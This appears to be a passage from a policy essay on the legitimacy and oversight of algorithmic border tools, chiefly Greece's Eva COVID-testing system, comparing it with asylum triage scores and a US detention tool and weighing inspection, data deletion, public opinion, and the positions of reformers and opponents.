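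None of these reasons justifies hiding that a tool exists, what it is for, whether it learns, or how often it is wrong. For the remaining details, an independent body can inspect everything in confidence and publish its conclusions without revealing the rules. Britain's borders inspector did something close to this in 2017, when it reported on the visa streaming tool and the risk of confirmation bias. However, according to Electronic Immigration Network's summary of the March 2026 legal opinion, the inspector currently has only limited oversight of the asylum tools.

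Confidential inspection works only if the inspector chooses what to look at. A good test is for the inspector to draw past decisions at random and have the authority reproduce each one from its records. If 2% of decisions cannot be reproduced, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The inspector could also submit invented cases that differ only in nationality, and compare test rates between groups.

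The inspector also needs a way to force changes. In Britain, ministers publish the inspector's reports, can remove material on national security grounds and do not have to accept the recommendations. The Greek authority could issue orders and fines, but the campaigners say even that was not enough at Samos. A stronger arrangement would allow the system to run only if it passed inspection.

### Expiry, deletion and new purposes

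An expiry date automatically ends the authority's permission to run the system on a fixed day unless somebody with the power to refuse renews it. A review date is weaker, because the system keeps running if nobody carries out the review. For an emergency system like Eva, permission could sensibly last one season. Renewal could depend on fresh results from random tests, a successful inspection and an up-to-date changelog.

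Deletion is harder, because appeals and audits need records that privacy law would otherwise require the authority to delete. The authority can keep the nightly estimates and allocations for years, since they name nobody, though it may have to merge very small groups so that people in them can't be identified. It can delete the file that links each household to its selection once the deadline for complaints and audits has passed.

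The effect of deleting a person's data depends on how the system learns. Eva used each test result in its estimates for about 16 days after the swab, then dropped it. If a system instead learns by retraining a model, an authority can delete a person's file from the training data, but the file still influences the model until staff train a new version without it.

A new purpose should need fresh approval even if the software stays the same. Travellers told Greece where they would stay so that contact tracers could find them, and the same addresses would be useful to police looking for people who had overstayed. The system's infection estimates would not help with this, because a country's infection rate does not indicate whether its citizens go home on time. An authority reusing the system would have to choose a new objective, justify the data again and repeat the evaluation. Without a formal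 approval step, the change could happen as quietly as it did with the US detention tool.

How Eva ended is only partly documented. The designers' results stop at the end of October 2020, and there seems to be no published evaluation of any later season. The allocation code remains public, so another government could adapt it. When the main paper on Eva appeared in September 2021, researchers could still apply to the Greek Ministry of Civil Protection for the full records, so the ministry presumably still had them almost a year after the last test. Whether it has since deleted them does not appear to be public. Keeping them that long was useful, because nobody could have fully checked the results without them. Greece could have kept them for such checks and still set a limit in August 2020, for instance by announcing that it would delete every household's record at the end of 2022 and keep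 only the totals.

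## Deciding whether such a system is legitimate

Even if Greece had published all of Eva's settings, passed an audit and deleted its records on time, a traveller could still have asked what gave Greek officials the right to pick people this way. That is a question about legitimacy, and neither good test results nor a lawyer's approval answers it.

### Effectiveness, legality and legitimacy

A system is effective if it achieves its objective, and legal if the law permits it. It is legitimate if the people it affects believe the authority has the right to run it, and there are good reasons to believe so.

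Whether a practice has statistical support, whether it is lawful and whether it is legitimate are separate questions. Statistics supported the British officers at Prague airport who questioned Roma travellers more sceptically, but the practice was still unlawful. Passenger screening in the EU is lawful, but travellers have no way to judge whether it deserves their acceptance. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, point out that member states don't have to report how often the screening flags innocent people. They cite an estimate that even a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year in the EU.

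A legitimate system needs good reasons behind it, and at least some of the people it affects must believe those reasons. Acceptance alone isn't enough, because people may accept a system only because they don't know how it works. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) summarises research linking people's sense that a procedure is fair to their view of the authority's legitimacy and their willingness to comply. Eva depended on that willingness because it relied on travellers to say truthfully where they had come from.

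Political scientists often divide legitimacy into input (who decides), throughput (how they decide) and output (what results follow). Eva is strongest on output, because it found more infected travellers than random testing would have with the same number of tests. Its procedure was reasonable, with daily checks by epidemiologists and a random draw among travellers of the same type, though there seems to have been no set way to contest a selection. Eva is weakest on input, because most of the people it selected, unlike Greek voters, could not remove the government that approved it.

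Almost every border system has the weakness that foreigners have no say in it. One argument for giving them a say is that a state can use force against them at its border, and it owes reasons to anyone it forces. A common reply is that people turned away by one country are still free to go elsewhere. This reply works fairly well for tourists. Greece also wanted their money, so it had a reason to keep the checks bearable even though they had no vote. The reply fails for someone in a detention cell, or for a refugee with nowhere safe to go.

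### What the public thinks

Most opinion research asks citizens about systems that officials will mainly use on other people. AFAR (Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum Seekers and Refugees), a European research project, surveyed about 1,500 people each in Germany, Italy, the UK, Estonia and Poland in the winter of 2024–25. Lenka Dražanová describes the results in *Public Perceptions Of Biometric Checks And Their Legal Significance* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

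Each person read one of nine versions of a story about fingerprint or face checks and rated its fairness from 0 to 10. The versions differed in who was checked (asylum seekers, other foreign visitors or the respondent's compatriots) and who decided (a border guard, a guard after an AI recommendation, or the AI in all but complex cases).

British respondents rated the most automated version as less fair than a guard's decision, while ratings in the other countries showed no consistent difference. Who was being checked clearly mattered only in Germany, where respondents rated checks on fellow Germans as less fair than checks on asylum seekers. About 170 people per country read each version, so the survey could have missed small differences, but it does not support the idea that people will trust a border check more because a machine runs it.

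Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared four ways of dividing the work in a study of 1,598 American online workers. Each participant read about one of the four in three settings, including refugee placement, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

| Who decides | Refugee placement | Average of all three settings |
|---|---|---|
| Official who sees the algorithm's advice and always does a full analysis too | 5.29 | 5.20 |
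| Official alone | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Official who usually just follows the algorithm | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.71 | 4.64 |

The option people preferred saves officials no time. They liked it partly because they expected it to be more accurate, but expected accuracy did not explain why they disliked letting the algorithm decide alone. A more accurate model might therefore not make full automation more popular.

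The third row shows a difficulty with basing legitimacy on public opinion. Participants rated an official who usually follows the algorithm about as highly as one who works without it, even though the first offers little protection against the algorithm's mistakes.

Finnish adults were willing to accept many false alarms in a survey about passenger screening. In April 2023, Wernick and colleagues asked 1,550 of them to imagine a computer screening 200 passengers and flagging some as possible criminals. Respondents learned how many of the flagged people were innocent, then chose whether to prioritize catching criminals or protecting privacy. From the answers, the researchers estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9%) and 22 per 200 ferry passengers (11.1%). At roughly the air rate, officials across the EU would have to check about 140,000 people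 a day by hand.

The number of real criminals in the story, from none to four, made no detectable difference to the answers, though it should have if respondents were weighing harms against benefits. They may instead have been expressing trust in the police, which is high in Finland. Only 2.1% said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination there, and the researchers suspect that many respondents thought of false alarms as something that happens to other people.

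For *Feeling the Algorithm*, Karpa and Gritsenko ran two experiments with 3,000 UK residents and interviewed 70 people about electronic travel permits. Participants understood little of how the systems worked but felt strongly about them. They rated systems lower if they seemed to conflict with their politics, and favoured familiar ones. If this is right, approval of a border system partly measures support for the immigration policy behind it, and could rise just because the system has been running for a while.

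None of these studies asked about a system that learns while in use.

### What migrants think

There is much less evidence from migrants themselves. Dutta and Jensen (2026), in *Security at the Border?*, interviewed six asylum seekers and refugees and six staff at a UK charity, while one of the two researchers spent three months observing its work. People described feeling "suspect by default" at the border, and some said the feeling lasted after they had gained legal status. The sample is not representative, because charity staff chose whom to introduce to the researcher. Staff also sometimes translated, and the interviews covered border screening in general rather than algorithms.

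The charity's chief executive contrasted the "red-carpet welcome" for Ukrainians with the long legal struggles of Afghans. That complaint is about policy, so a more accurate tool wouldn't resolve it.

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort overseas applications for temporary visas by risk, and has published an impact assessment of it. The system is not publicly known to learn while in use. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. Applicants tried to work out the reasons for decisions by comparing their cases with each other. They also experienced waiting as a harm in itself, which the official assessment did not adequately capture. People with long delays or refusals are probably more likely to post, so the discussions can't establish how common these experiences are, but they do indicate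 that publishing the assessment did not give these applicants an explanation they could use.

### Designers and officials

Eva's designers saw it as an improvement on blunter rules. In WBUR's *Smarter health*, a 2022 American radio report, Hamsa Bastani contrasts it with quarantining all tourists, testing everyone, or colour-coding whole countries. A Greek official said in July 2020 that Eva helped the country prepare to reopen and gave the government flexibility.

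The comparison with quarantine makes a strong case that targeted checks are less restrictive. For every 1,000 arriving households, a two-week quarantine would mean 14,000 household-days of isolation. Under Eva, about 167 of every 1,000 were tested and isolated for up to two days, which is at most 334 household-days.

But Greece originally planned to test arrivals at random, which would have isolated the same number of people. Eva was no less restrictive than that plan, and it was more restrictive than an open border with no tests. It also missed about two-thirds of infected arrivals, so it protected residents less than a quarantine that everyone obeyed would have.

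The designers can reply that random testing would have needed far more tests to find as many infections. This is a good reply, but it supports a different claim, that Eva provided more protection for a given amount of restriction. Whether Eva left travellers freer depends on what the government would otherwise have done.

The radio report also raised the question of who would make sure other countries didn't use the same technique to reinforce discrimination. Bastani shared the concern and answered that algorithms learn from outcomes, so they can correct officials' unfounded beliefs about who poses a risk. That is true when the recorded outcome is a laboratory result, but not when it is another official's refusal. His answer also left open who would prevent such misuse, even though Canada and several European countries had already approached the team about Eva.

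### Reformers

Reformers accept some of these systems as legitimate if rules and institutions ensure that the authority publishes the systems' limits, tests them before relying on them, and gives people an appeal that can change the result. The Nature editorial excerpted by The Living Library called for countries to agree on rules for AI and big data before the next pandemic, so that governments could use these tools quickly and safely.

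In Verfassungsblog's *Introduction to the Symposium on Algorithmic Fairness for Asylum Seekers and Refugees* (2025), Cathryn Costello and Mirko Duković recall that studies of whole bodies of asylum decisions found a great deal of arbitrariness and discrimination by human officials. This gave the AFAR researchers a further reason not to reject new technology outright, since they saw it as a possible solution as well as a problem. According to Verfassungsblog's summaries of their posts, other contributors want files that show what a system did with a person's information, and a role for migrants in designing the systems.

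The danger is that such conditions become paperwork that makes a bad system look respectable. AlgorithmWatch's *No Access to Border Tech* reports that the EU's ethics process has only ever rejected one proposal for border-technology research. (Applicants may have dropped or rewritten others, so the figure doesn't prove that the process is a formality.)

According to Pulitzer Center's *Greek Data Watchdog To Rule on AI Systems in Refugee Camps* (2023), the EU's rights agency warned in June 2021 that Centaur, a surveillance system in Greece's refugee camps, needed a thorough impact assessment. Greece did not carry out its assessments until months after the camp systems began operating, and the first one for Centaur left out the drones and the software that analyses movement.

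Reformers can point out that the same body of law later allowed Greece's regulator to fine the ministry, that a legal challenge led Britain to drop its visa streaming tool, and that neither would have happened without rules. This argument seems right, but it supports only conditions that somebody can enforce. If reformers can't name a result that would make them switch a system off, their position is hard to distinguish from support for it.

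### Opponents

Petra Molnar, a lawyer who helped found the Migration and Technology Monitor, argues that governments try out technology on people who have little power to refuse it. Her report draws on more than 40 conversations with refugees and other people on the move, including a young Eritrean man called Adissu, who said of border guards, "Their computers hate us too." EDRi's *Technological testing grounds, border tech is experimenting with people’s lives* introduces the report.

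Part of the argument is legal. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2021), summarising a discussion of Molnar's work, says that non-citizens have fewer rights and protections than EU citizens, and describes borders as largely unregulated "gray zones" for experiments. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, a digital rights group, described Greece's camps to the Pulitzer Center as "spectacular experimentation".

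Legitimacy also depends on the policy a system serves. Access Now describes AI as part of wider systems of "over-surveillance, criminalisation, structural discrimination, and violence", and has called for a ban on predictions that help states stop people from crossing borders. Greater accuracy does not answer this objection, because if coastguards use a forecast of where boats will cross to push refugees back, a better forecast means that more people lose the chance to claim asylum.

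*A dangerous precedent*, by the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes Access Now, condemned the EU's AI Act for creating a separate, weaker framework for migration and policing. The coalition also wants governments to reconsider spending on surveillance. EU funding for Greece's borders rose from almost €303 million in 2014–2020 to a projected sum of over €1 billion in 2021–2027, according to Statewatch figures quoted by the Pulitzer Center. Mohammed, a Palestinian living in the Samos camp, which had water cuts almost daily, said that people needed water and food more.

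A ban on the tool would still leave decisions to officials, whose decisions can also be arbitrary, as the AFAR researchers point out. Opponents of the tool can reply that a prejudiced officer affects only the cases they handle, while a faulty tool can affect every applicant and make prejudice look objective. They can also say that unfair officials are a reason for better training and legal aid. Both points are fair, but neither helps an applicant whose case is before an unfair official now.

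Eva doesn't fit easily with the argument that these systems are tested on powerless people, because its subjects were largely tourists, whom Greece was keen to attract. Scoop's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* reports that the coalition called for a ban on automated risk assessment and profiling in an earlier campaign over the AI Act. Such a ban, if interpreted broadly, could have covered Eva too.

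People on the move don't all agree about surveillance either. Heba, a Syrian mother of three in the Samos camp, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the cameras and other security measures made her feel safe. Her view can't show what the whole camp thinks, but campaigners and officials should both be careful about speaking for the people who live there.

The positions of opponents and reformers overlap. Access Now asked for both bans and a longer list of high-risk systems. Molnar, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Nothing about us without us* (2024), wants people with experience of migration to examine technology's "creative solutions" as well as its harms. Opponents and reformers disagree mainly over whether safeguards can ever be enough when the policy itself is unjust.

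### Three uses compared

Much of the dispute is about four questions: whether the purpose is acceptable, whether the people affected have a say, whether officials can undo the harm, and what would happen without the system. The answers vary widely between uses. The table includes Eva's swab, the US tool's detention recommendation, and an asylum score from a hypothetical model that sorts claims by how likely they are to succeed.

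| | Health swab for tourists | Asylum triage score | Detention recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Learned while in use | Trained on past decisions, perhaps retrained | Fixed rules that staff edited |
| Purpose | Finding infections, which most people accept | Faster decisions, or faster refusals | Making people attend hearings, or deterring and removing them |
| Say for those affected | No vote, but they can holiday elsewhere | No vote, and often nowhere safe to go | No vote, and no freedom to leave |
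| Undoing the harm | A day or two of isolation soon ends | An appeal may come too late to prevent a return to danger | Nobody can give back the weeks in custody |
| Realistic alternative | Random tests, quarantine or a closed border | A queue by date, or an official's judgement | Release with reporting duties, or an official's judgement |

The reformers' conditions seem sufficient for the swab. Travellers can share its purpose, since they may catch the infection too, and a mistake does them little harm. A cautious opponent could still worry that officials would reuse the system for immigration control, unless any new purpose needed fresh approval.

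The asylum score is much harder to defend. In a contribution that Costello and Duković summarise, Maya Ellen Hertz and two colleagues argue against wholesale automation because asylum decisions lack a ground truth. No test can confirm that someone would have faced torture at home. A model trained on past decisions learns what officials decided, including the arbitrary decisions that made automation attractive.

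Mistakes also harm some people far more than others. Suppose the score wrongly sends 500 of 10,000 claims to a fast-refusal track, and appeals correct 400 of them. The other 100 claimants may be sent back to danger, and retraining the model next year will not help them.

The case for such a system is stronger if the score can only move strong claims forward and an official still examines each one before granting protection. Hertz and colleagues see room for this kind of supporting role, such as steering officials away from common errors. But with a fixed number of caseworkers, everyone else waits longer, and the Canadian applicants' experience suggests that waiting is harmful. The realistic alternative may be a queue ordered by date, which requires no guess about anyone's claim. Derya Ozkul, who led AFAR's mapping of these technologies, told AMES News that faster decisions are welcome but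 that such tools are "a temporary fix" that could lead to the rejection of legitimate claims.

The case against such systems is strongest for detention. People disagree about its purpose, the detained person can't opt out or vote, and even a successful appeal can't restore the time lost. The argument that human judgement is arbitrary could still favour a tool that reliably recommended release for people who pose little risk, which was the original aim of the US tool. But officials removed release from its options, and the people it scored couldn't stop them. A system that learned while in use would make this worse, because it would have to learn largely from the decisions it was supposed to improve.
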